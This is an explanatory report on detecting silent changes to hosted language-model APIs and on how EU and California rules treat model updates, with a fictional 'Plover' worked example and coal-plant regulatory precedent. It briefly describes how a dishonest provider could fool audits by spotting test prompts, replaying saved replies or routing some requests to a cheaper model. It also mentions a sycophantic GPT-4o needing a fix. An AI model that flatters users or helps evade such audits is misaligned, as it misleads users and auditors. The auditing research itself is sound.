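*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a general statistical test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The paper's main simulations used 25 Wikipedia passages and an average of ten continuations of each. They compared pairs of continuations and counted the positions where both had the same token. If continuations from the two sources match each other less often than continuations from the same source do, the sources probably differ. The auditor can check that the difference in match rates isn't due to chance by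 repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups.

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect lower numerical precision and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia passages.

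Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.)

Auditors can also use the test on closed models if they have a trusted source of answers for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, using the official services as the reference. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers from the official GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples collected.

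### The rank-based test

An auditor who can run the genuine model locally can use a test that is harder for a provider to spot. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent 100 ordinary user prompts to a service, once each, and generated 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by where its tokens fell in the local model's ranking of likely next tokens, then ranked the service's answer among the 100 local ones by score. If the two models are identical, these ranks should be spread evenly across prompts, which a standard test checks at the 5 percent level.

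To imitate a provider that swaps models for only some requests, the researchers varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from zero to 100 percent and averaged the detection rate across all shares. The average was 86 to 90 percent for hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's restraints. It was 39 to 64 percent for 4-bit weights on general conversation, and 5 to 13 percent for 8-bit weights. The test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

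Zhu and colleagues found that harmless differences can make a model look changed. When they ran the same Llama model on another type of Nvidia chip, the rank-based test flagged it as changed 9.4 percent of the time and Gao and colleagues' test 14.2 percent, instead of the intended 5 percent. Gao and colleagues' test also flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21 percent of the time.

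### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could use. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to monitor models very cheaply. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers averaged several readings for each token. They then measured how far the averages moved between two periods and shuffled the readings to see how often chance produced as large a gap.

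In laboratory tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Updates made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights, were harder to detect. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (individual models at individual providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers set a very high threshold for an alarm, at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, but they could not measure the false-alarm rate. When asked about suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

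Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing.

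The auditor tries many short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that produce different replies, called border inputs. It samples these 50 times to set a baseline, then checks them regularly with a few more requests. With one border input and two equally likely tokens, the chance that every request returns the same token is 25 percent for three requests and 0.2 percent for ten. The researchers reduced false alarms by using up to five border inputs and counting a change only if it lasted at least four days.

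Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. In laboratory tests, the researchers' method for detecting changes performed almost as well as log-probability tracking, for about $2.20 a year.

### Finding the cause of a change

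| Method | What the auditor needs | Changes detected in tests | Main gaps | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmarks | Answers to fixed questions | Large shifts on the tasks tested | Anything the questions don't cover | Depends on the number of questions |
| Model Equality Testing | Reference answers | Fine-tuning, lower precision, hidden system prompts, replaced models | 16-bit precision | Set at 5% or 1%, but other hardware can raise it |
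| Rank-based test | The genuine weights | Fine-tuning, 4-bit precision, hidden system prompts, replaced models | Most 8-bit versions, all closed models | Set at 5%, with the same caution |
| Log-probability tracking | A service that reveals token probabilities | One step of fine-tuning, removed or altered weights | Light LoRA fine-tuning | Unknown in real use |
| Border inputs | Replies at the lowest randomness setting | Fine-tuning, removed or altered weights, a redirected name | Services with no border inputs | 25% for three requests on one two-way tie, lower with more |

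None of these methods alone can distinguish new weights from lower precision, an edited system prompt, different routing or new hardware, but an auditor can sometimes rule out a cause. Gao and colleagues ruled out 16-bit precision by comparing each Llama service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights and flagging it only if it differed from both. If a closed model changes in the consumer app but not in the developer interface, the cause is probably in the app.

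Routing is especially hard to isolate because it may affect only some requests. If a provider sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 73 percent chance that three test requests will all go to the usual model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that none revealed in its responses how it had routed a request.

A dishonest provider could exploit this by mixing answers from two models at random, one of the attacks analysed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). It could also recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. The provider could easily spot a stream of requests containing only the letter "x" and return replies it had saved earlier. The rank-based test is less vulnerable because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider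 that knows exactly how it works.

Providers can also limit testing openly. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive there, whatever the reason for the rule. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or limit competing products in ways that could discourage benchmarking.

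Stronger proof is possible if the provider cooperates. The model host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, so a customer can request the exact version it tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can verify which software is running inside them.

### What a detected change proves

A detected change is evidence that a service's answers differ from a reference or from its own earlier answers. It doesn't prove that the provider changed the weights, let alone that the new weights came from another large pre-training run, the change that would end a model's legacy status under the European Commission's guidelines.

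The size of the difference doesn't settle the question either. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although Perplexity sold it under the Llama name. Conversely, their test distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 75 percent of the time, even though models of such different sizes normally come from separate pre-training runs. Knowledge of more recent events would be weak evidence too, because a provider can add it through continued pre-training.

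The evidence is more useful where the legal test concerns behaviour, as it does for high-risk systems in the EU and arguably for modified models under California's SB 53. The auditor has to test the legally relevant behaviour, such as a hiring tool's rankings or a model's dangerous abilities. A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" may come from a single step of fine-tuning with no practical effect. Chauvin and colleagues sensibly propose using their cheap method as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

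Outsiders also struggle to show that a provider's published safety tests no longer apply. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider match a response to the evaluation of the exact model that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't connect the names.

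An auditor who expects a dispute should save every raw answer with its time, model name and settings, and run the same test on an unchanged local model to rule out faults in its own software. The results can contradict a provider's claim that nothing changed and narrow the change down to a particular day or week. Proof of a new pre-training run would be in the provider's training records, which the AI Office can demand for the snapshots released around that time.

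## A worked example: classifying one model's update log

The language model Plover, its provider, its customer and its update log are fictional, but the laws and deadlines are real.

The provider trained Plover with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and placed it on the EU market on 10 May 2025. Plover is therefore a legacy model with a deadline of 2 August 2027. It is available in the EU and California as a chat app and through a developer interface. The provider has annual revenue above $500 million, has signed the whole Code of Practice and has no other large models.

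| Entry | Date | Change | FLOP added | Total FLOP behind the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 May 2025 | First version | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| A | June 2025 | Alias moves to a snapshot with more post-training | 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| B | September 2025 | New system prompt, affecting only tone and length | None | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| C | 20 January 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
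| D | May 2026 | Same weights served at lower numerical precision | None | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| E | 20 August 2026 | Smaller distilled model takes over the alias | Depends on the method | 4 × 10^24, or just over 4.6 × 10^25 |
| F | 12 November 2026 | New pre-training run under the old name | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| G | March 2027 | Customer fine-tunes version C and sells it in the EU in a hiring tool | 2 × 10^23 | 4.62 × 10^25 |

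### The classification

An answer is "clear" if the law or official guidance settles it and there is little argument against it. It is "arguable" if it is the better answer but a court or regulator could reasonably choose another, and "unknown" if it depends on a fact missing from the log. The California column covers SB 53 and the state's law on documenting training data, AB 2013.

| Entry | EU model test | EU system test | California | Code of Practice |
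|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same model, due August 2027. Clear | No effect. Clear | Neither law applied yet. Clear | Safety chapter not yet published. Clear |
| B | Same model, because the weights are unchanged. Clear | No effect, because the chat app is not high-risk. Clear | Neither law applied yet. Clear | Nothing due for a change of tone. Clear |
| C | Same model, because the original provider did the training. Arguable | No effect. Clear | No SB 53 report, because the total is below 10^26; new AB 2013 documentation. Clear | No assessment due before August 2027. Arguable |
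| D | Same model, because there was no new pre-training run. Clear | No effect. Clear | No SB 53 report (clear); AB 2013 documentation only if performance changed materially (arguable) | No assessment due before August 2027. Arguable |
| E | Depends on how the provider made the smaller model. Unknown | Chat app keeps its 2 December 2026 deadline for marking output. Arguable | No SB 53 report; new AB 2013 documentation. Clear | Depends on the model test. Unknown |
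| F | New model, with duties from release. Clear | Same as E. Arguable | SB 53 report and AB 2013 documentation. Clear | Full assessment and Model Report before release. Clear |
| G | Customer does not become a model provider. Arguable | Exempt from the high-risk rules until a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027. Clear | Nothing due, because the tool is sold only in the EU. Clear | Nothing due from the customer. Arguable |

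Entry A added one thirtieth of the original compute. The new snapshot came out before 2 August 2025, so it would have the 2027 deadline even if it counted as a separate model. Entry B would be harder to classify if the new prompt had also included instructions for using a web browser, because adding tools can be a reason to reopen a risk assessment.

Entry D is the same model, but it may create more assessment work for the provider later. Version C can't serve as the safe reference model that would lighten D's assessment under the European Commission's Code, because it came out after July 2025 and has not been fully assessed. The June 2025 snapshot could serve, but D includes all the training from January 2026 and will probably beat it on the relevant benchmarks. If D is still on sale when Plover's safety duties begin in August 2027, the provider will probably have to assess either C or D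 in full.

Entry F is a new model despite its old name, and some of its deadlines came well before its release. Suppose the provider settled the compute budget on 1 June 2026. It then knew that the model would exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it had until 15 June to notify the Commission and give its compute estimate to two significant figures. A signatory must also approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, so by 13 July if it notified on 15 June. The provider had to begin testing by 15 October to fit in 20 business days before the release on 12 November.

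The provider became a frontier developer under California law when it started this run, because the law's definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. It therefore needed a published safety framework before it had a frontier model to sell. The chat app is probably still the system launched in May 2025. If so, the provider had another 20 days to start marking the model's output, even though the model was new in every other respect.

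### Entry C: the same training by a provider or a customer

Suppose a customer had licensed Plover's weights and done the January 2026 training itself. Under the one-third test, the calculation would be:

**1.5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 × 10^25 = 50 percent**

If the customer had started from the June 2025 snapshot, the share would be 48 percent. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the customer would become a provider. The result doesn't depend on knowing Plover's compute exactly. If the true total were 30 percent above 3.1 × 10^25, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25, which is still less than the customer used. If the customer could not estimate the total at all, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and the customer would have used 4.5 times that amount.

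The result depends on which compute the customer counts. Suppose 9 × 10^24 FLOP went into generating answers during reinforcement learning and 6 × 10^24 into adjusting the weights. Both parts should count here because Plover has systemic risk. If the customer counted only the second part, as it would for a model without systemic risk, the share would fall to 19 percent and the customer would not become a provider.

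The customer would have to notify the Commission, document its changes and assess the risks with no transition period. For identical training, the original provider has until August 2027, more than 18 months later. Clifford Chance notes that the guidelines seem to avoid expressly calling a customer's modified version a new model. A customer might use this to claim the 2027 deadline too, but the claim would be weak because the guidelines give such a customer duties of its own.

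The provider's position is stronger but still open to dispute. Orrick's reading would settle the question, but Clifford Chance describes the guidelines' answers as partial, and a court might not accept the 2027 deadline for an update this large.

California's two laws also produce different results. Plover's total of 4.6 × 10^25 is less than half the SB 53 threshold, so the provider does not have to report on catastrophic risk. It would take almost four more updates of the same size to reach 10^26. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, and it required the provider to document Plover's training data by 1 January 2026. The provider had to do so again before releasing version C, because training on this scale almost certainly changed the model's performance materially.

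California law therefore required the provider to describe the January training data about a year and a half before its EU training summary was due. The provider could then hardly tell the Commission in 2027 that it had no record of that data.

Under the Code, Plover's provider can probably delay a full assessment until August 2027. But if the training made the model much better at hacking, the added risk began in January 2026.

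### Entry E: two ways to make a smaller model

The log records the alias's switch to a distilled model, but not which weights the provider started from. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters (individual weights) and Plover, its teacher, has 400 billion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while generating text takes two.

In one version of events, the provider trained the student from random weights on 20 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which Plover had generated:

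**Training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP**

**Generating Plover's text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP**

**Total: 4 × 10^24 FLOP**

The total leaves out the compute used to train Plover itself, as the European Commission's guidelines allow. The student had its own foundational training run, so it is probably a new model. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary were due on 20 August 2026, 18 days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Its total is 40 percent of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the safety duties would apply only if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

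In the other version, the provider removed most of Plover's weights and used a short round of distillation to recover the lost performance. The student is then a later stage of Plover, and nothing is due until August 2027. But the compute used to train the weights it kept also counts, which brings the total to just over 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider might object that teacher compute doesn't count in distillation, but the better view is that it counts here because the student contains some of the teacher's weights as well as learning from its output.

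These two students could be the same size and give equally good answers. One would need its paperwork immediately and probably have no safety duties, while the other would need nothing for almost a year and then have to meet both sets of duties. An outsider could not reliably tell them apart by testing them, so the provider has to state in its change record where the student's weights came from.

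This uncertainty makes no difference in California. Both totals are below 10^26, so neither student needs an SB 53 report. Both need AB 2013 documentation, because replacing the model behind the alias with a much smaller one materially changes the service.

### Entry G: a small modification in a hiring tool

The customer in entry G starts from version C, so the one-third test uses C's total compute:

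**2 × 10^23 ÷ 4.6 × 10^25 = 0.4 percent**

The customer could have used about 77 times as much compute before reaching the threshold of 1.5 × 10^25. If it knew only that Plover had systemic risk, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 would be about 17 times what it used. If it did not know this and treated Plover as an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, and the customer's compute would appear to be six times that threshold.

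This mistake is easy to make with a legacy model, because Plover's provider doesn't have to give customers technical documentation until August 2027. The customer should ask for the compute figure in its contract.

Teaching Plover to rank job applications probably doesn't change its general capabilities enough to make the customer a provider. This is arguable because the threshold is only an indicator, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that much smaller modifications have materially changed a model. The customer should still test the fine-tuned model on other tasks, because narrow training can have much wider effects.

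The customer is also the provider of the hiring tool, which is a high-risk system. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the customer could sell the tool to one private employer in March 2027 and the same design to hundreds more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Its fixed copy of version C also helps the customer keep the exemption, which it could lose by switching to the model from entry F in 2028.

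While the exemption lasts, the AI Act may not require anyone to check whether the fine-tuning made the tool less fair to applicants. Plover's provider will have to assess its own model for systemic risks from August 2027, but those duties don't cover the accuracy of a customer's hiring tool. The customer's modification is too small to trigger the Act's duties for models, and its tool is exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, so the customer has good reason to test the rankings before selling the tool.

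## How firms could exploit the rules

Plover's provider kept its August 2027 deadline even after a very large round of training, and its customer could sell an exempt hiring tool for years. Neither planned its updates around the law, and a firm that did could gain more. To prove that a firm exploited a transition rule, an investigator has to show what the firm did and that the rule was a reason for doing it. Outsiders can often show what a firm did, but they would probably need its internal documents to show why. Most public claims about AI providers are therefore allegations or inferences, and nobody appears to have published proof that a provider timed or shaped an update to avoid a duty.

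American air-pollution law offers much better evidence of how firms respond to rules of this kind.

### Coal plants and New Source Review

Congress added New Source Review to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Anyone who builds a large power plant, or makes a "major modification" to an old one, needs a permit and must install strict pollution controls. For coal plants this usually meant a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of $25 million to $150 million to install one on a 100-megawatt boiler and up to $2 million a year to run it. Lawmakers expected the exempt older plants to last about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

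Owners of exempt plants could still carry out "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement". The scope of that phrase was still in considerable dispute almost 30 years after the programme began, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). In November 1999 the Justice Department, acting for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. According to Bushnell and Wolfram's *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), the industry accused the EPA of radically redefining routine maintenance. The EPA denied changing the rule.

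The best-known case began in 2000 and concerned Duke Energy, which ran 30 coal units in the Carolinas. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* describes how Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes between 1988 and 2000 so that ageing units would last longer and could run more hours a day. Many of the replacements cost several times the original price of the whole unit. Duke did not ask the EPA whether the work needed a permit.

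Duke argued that it had made no major modification because its units emitted no more per hour than before. But if an owner runs a unit for 7,000 hours a year instead of 5,000, its annual emissions rise by 40 percent even if its hourly rate stays the same. Two lower courts accepted the hourly test. In *Envtl. Defense v. Duke Energy Corp* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that result because the EPA's regulations for this programme clearly measured annual emissions. The Court did not find that Duke had broken the law, and it left open Duke's complaint that the EPA was retroactively attacking 20 years of accepted practice.

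The outcomes of other cases depended on their facts. The U.S. District Court (2014) found that projects at two plants, Hatfield and Mitchell, were routine maintenance and that the owners were not liable. In *United States of America v. Ameren Missouri* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that violations at one plant had led to more than 162,000 tons of excess sulphur dioxide.

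### The effect on plant life

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why an exemption keeps old equipment in use. A firm retires a machine when its rising maintenance costs exceed what it earns. Stricter rules for new machines make replacements more expensive, so the old machine stays profitable for longer.

The newest estimate of this effect comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. That implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. Owners also ran exempt boilers for around 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimates that the additional sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

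The damage figure is less certain than the finding about retirement. In the 2022 version of the study, Bialek and colleagues put the damage as high as $65 billion a year, though both versions found that exempt boilers lasted longer and ran more. Exempt boilers also differ from newer ones in many ways, so the results depend on how well the researchers accounted for size, location and other regulations. In a 2006 draft, Bushnell and Wolfram compared retirements across regions with stricter and looser rules and called their evidence on this point "intriguing, but not conclusive".

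### Why AI models are a poor match for power plants

According to Stavins, an exemption does more harm the longer a product naturally lasts. For example, in one study Stavins surveys, stricter American emission standards for new cars cut sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, because some drivers kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent over the first four years, but by 1990, after the old cars had started to disappear, they were 4.5 percent below the level expected without the standards.

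Providers replace AI models far more often than drivers replace cars. A two-year exemption makes little difference for a model such as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google plans to replace after nine weeks. Electricity from a 1965 plant is as useful to a customer as electricity from a new one, but users soon notice that an old model gives worse answers. Competition therefore pushes providers to replace their models even when the law gives them a reason to wait.

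An old coal plant is usually dirtier than a new one, whereas an old general-purpose model is usually less able to help with a cyberattack than its successor. Keeping the old model on sale may therefore be safer, unless its safeguards are much weaker.

The comparison works better for a pre-training run, because a provider can keep building on the same weights long after it has retired the first model made from them. It works best for high-risk systems sold to private firms. An employer may keep using the same hiring software for many years, and the exemption for that software has no end date.

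### Releasing just before a cut-off date

A provider can gain years of extra time to comply by releasing a model or system a few weeks earlier. Providers of general-purpose models gained two years if their models reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems can gain more, because the exemption can last indefinitely and, under recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, a single early sale covers later units. A firm could therefore sell a barely finished hiring tool to one friendly customer in November 2027 and offer it to everyone else afterwards.

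An outsider would see a cluster of releases shortly before the cutoff date, perhaps with few customers and thin documentation. A firm that released a barely finished tool could lose the exemption by finishing it later, because that might require a significant design change. A model provider doesn't face this risk, because later training counts as part of the same lifecycle.

Nobody has documented firms rushing to release models before the 2025 date. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it. The date made no difference if GPT-5 came from an older pre-training run, but if it came from a new one, releasing it a week earlier would have given OpenAI two more years to comply, and the company apparently didn't let the deadline set its schedule. Open Future suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that providers without training summaries were "effectively buying time", but this concerns late paperwork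 rather than early releases.

### Building for years on one legacy pre-training run

A provider can continue to train weights from before August 2025 and sell the resulting models under new version numbers. The European Commission's lifecycle test supports this until August 2027, as Clifford Chance noted. A firm that follows a regulator's published interpretation isn't breaking the law, even if doing so defeats part of the law's purpose.

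To outsiders, this would look like a series of releases without training summaries. The models might also divide text into tokens in the same way, but that is weak evidence of a shared base model because a provider can reuse a token vocabulary in a new pre-training run. The main limits on this strategy are the 2027 deadline and competition from firms with newer base models.

Building several models from one pre-training run is normal engineering practice. Pre-training a large model is expensive, and providers were reusing the results before the EU's duties for models began, as OpenAI did with its updates to GPT-4o. To prove exploitation, an investigator would need evidence that a provider postponed or misdescribed a new run because of the deadline. No such evidence is public. OpenAI's training summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence against exploitation in those cases,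 because the company says in them that it did not make these models by modifying earlier ones.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

A customer could split training worth 40 percent of a model's original compute into four rounds of 10 percent, then argue that each round is a separate modification below the EU's one-third threshold. The provider of an exempt hiring tool could spread a redesign over a year of minor updates. A developer in California could release several slightly modified models instead of one "substantially modified" model.

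To an outsider, splitting a large change into frequent small updates would look like careful maintenance. A regulator can limit this strategy by adding up the compute used across updates and comparing each version with a fixed baseline, which also shows how far the model has drifted over time. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission need not treat artificially divided updates as separate.

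There is no documented AI case, but American regulators once wrote a rule that made this approach easy. In 2003 the EPA decided that replacing a plant's components would not trigger New Source Review if the work cost less than 20 percent of the whole unit's value. The new parts had to do the same job as the old ones, and the unit had to keep its basic design and stay within its emission limits. Five projects at 19 percent each could renew 95 percent of a unit's value without triggering the review. Bushnell and Wolfram judged that the high threshold effectively removed the risk that an existing plant would have to install new controls.

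EPA (2004) found that the rule change had seriously hampered enforcement. The cases then under way could have cut sulphur dioxide emissions from 97 generating units by 1.75 million tons a year. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006.

### Moving an alias instead of announcing a release

A provider can point an existing name to a new model and say little about it. EU law doesn't require a new name or a public announcement for each model. The provider gains no extra time this way, because the deadline depends on where the weights came from, but keeping the old name might reduce the chance that anyone asks about the new model.

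Users might notice that the answers had changed, and an auditor who tracked token probabilities could tell when the switch happened. The provider must also publish a training summary for a new model and give the model's versioned name, which limits the strategy. California's reporting duty also applies whatever the developer calls the model.

The practice of serving a newer model under an old name is well documented. Google, for example, redirected "gemini-2.5-pro" to a newer model. But Google published a notice, and the redirect keeps customers' software working after the old model shuts down. OpenAI doesn't identify the snapshots behind "chat-latest", which makes its updates harder to check but doesn't show that the company wanted to hide a new model from regulators.

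### Putting new capability into prompts, tools or routing

Some improvements need no training. A provider can give a model more time to reason, connect it to new tools, rewrite its instructions or send more requests to the strongest model in its range. The EU's lifecycle test and the compute thresholds in the EU and California concern training, so they don't cover these changes. Davidson and colleagues found that the gains can still be large.

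The likely sign of exploitation is that a provider's app improves while the same model stays unchanged in the developer interface. For newer models with systemic risk, signatories of the Code of Practice must consider whether new tools or extra computation require reopening the risk assessment. That check mostly doesn't apply to legacy models until August 2027. In a high-risk system, a new tool can count as a significant design change even if the model's weights stay the same.

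Providers make such changes all the time, and there is no public evidence that they do so for legal reasons. Editing a prompt is much cheaper and faster than retraining, and easier to reverse, so a provider would usually choose it anyway.

### Long preview periods

A provider might label a model a "preview" for months and claim that its duties begin only with the final release. In the EU the label should make no difference, because making a model available in any form counts as placing it on the market. California leaves slightly more room for this tactic, because evaluation by outsiders doesn't count as deployment and a developer could try to describe a broad customer trial as an evaluation.

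An outsider could judge a provider's claim that a preview is an evaluation by checking who can sign up, whether they pay and whether the provider collects their findings. A preview open to any paying customer for six months would be hard to defend as an evaluation.

Previews ordinarily exist to let developers find faults before the provider promises stability. Nobody has documented a provider prolonging a preview to avoid these duties. Under Article 111(3), a provider had more to gain by releasing a preview early, because a public preview in July 2025 would have secured the 2027 deadline for a model that the provider didn't finish until 2026.

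### Keeping an old system unchanged

The coal plants are the closest precedent here. The provider of an exempt high-risk system can avoid significant changes and keep selling the old design to new customers. This gives it a cost advantage over a competitor that has to pay for a conformity assessment.

A firm that keeps selling an old version in the EU while offering a clearly better one elsewhere may be exploiting the exemption. But customers may refuse to buy outdated software, and a supplier may retire the model behind it, though a firm that runs its own copy of the weights can keep using the model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

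Firms can't have used this strategy yet, because the high-risk rules have not begun. But the evidence from coal plants makes it reasonable to predict that they will use it for software that customers rarely replace. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without significant limits create undesirable incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. Their criticism applies to the open-ended exemption for private firms' high-risk systems.

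### Retiring a legacy model just before its deadline

A provider could sell a legacy model until July 2027, withdraw it and never publish a summary of its training data. Article 111(3) makes no exception for withdrawn models, so the duty arguably remains. But the AI Office might see little point in demanding user documentation for a model that nobody can use. Copyright holders would lose the most, because the provider would already have used their work.

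If a provider retired older models to avoid complying, outsiders would see several shutdown dates just before 2 August 2027. This strategy fails if the provider still sells a later version from the same pre-training run. Under the lifecycle test, it has then retired only a snapshot, and the model still has to comply. A provider also cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

The known retirements appear to have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI plans to stop offering GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to most developers more than six months before the deadline. A firm that wanted the full benefit of the transition period would keep selling them until the summer. Old models also occupy chips that a provider could use for newer ones.

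### The danger of discouraging safety updates

If every change ended an exemption, these strategies would be harder to use, but providers would also have a reason to leave faults unfixed. For example, the provider of an exempt hiring tool might discover in 2028 that it ranks older applicants too low. Retraining would cost €50,000, but if the new version counted as a significant design change, meeting the high-risk requirements would cost another €400,000, making the fix nine times as expensive. A provider that cared only about cost might leave the fault in place and risk being sued.

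Power companies made the same complaint about New Source Review. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made two units more reliable and fuel-efficient. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification. To avoid the permit requirements, the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level. Critics said this limit reduced the benefits. The National Coal Council, an industry group, said the programme was potentially "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".

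Bushnell and Wolfram tested this complaint with data from 329 coal plants. The rules posed little risk to plants that already had scrubbers, so the researchers used them as a comparison group for plants without scrubbers. They looked at 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was at its height. In one version of the analysis, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the comparison group, but several other versions showed no statistically clear effect. The researchers found no loss of fuel efficiency and could rule out a loss of 1 percent or more.

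Their published paper, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), also found that stricter enforcement reduced investment but had no discernible effect on emissions. The comparison is imperfect because the plants with scrubbers were larger and newer, and some owners may have caught up on investment after enforcement eased. Still, the harm seems to have been much smaller than the industry predicted. Enforcement may even have helped. Bialek and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which plants cut their emissions when a lawsuit became likely.

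These results are only partly reassuring for AI, because a faulty update can affect millions of people within days. If the law had treated every change to the weights as a new model and required 20 business days of testing, a newly trained fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o would have had to wait about four weeks. OpenAI could restore an older version, but a provider that discovers a fault in all its earlier versions could not safely do so.

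The current EU rules already create a smaller version of this problem. There is a good argument that a repair that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification, since the usual test is whether a change creates new hazards or increases risk. But in recital 39 the European Union says that "any significant change to the design" ends the exemption, and it makes no exception for improvements. Until the Commission clarifies this, a cautious lawyer could advise the provider of the hiring tool to correct the rankings with a minor adjustment and put off the retraining that would fix the cause.

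## Rules designed for continuous updates

A good rule for updates lets providers fix faults quickly without letting them rebuild an exempt product. Regulators of medical devices and cars faced this problem before AI lawmakers did, and some of their solutions could work for hosted models too.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually needs a new application. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the maker to describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

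In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including how often the maker expects to make it and whether software will apply it automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will limit the risks

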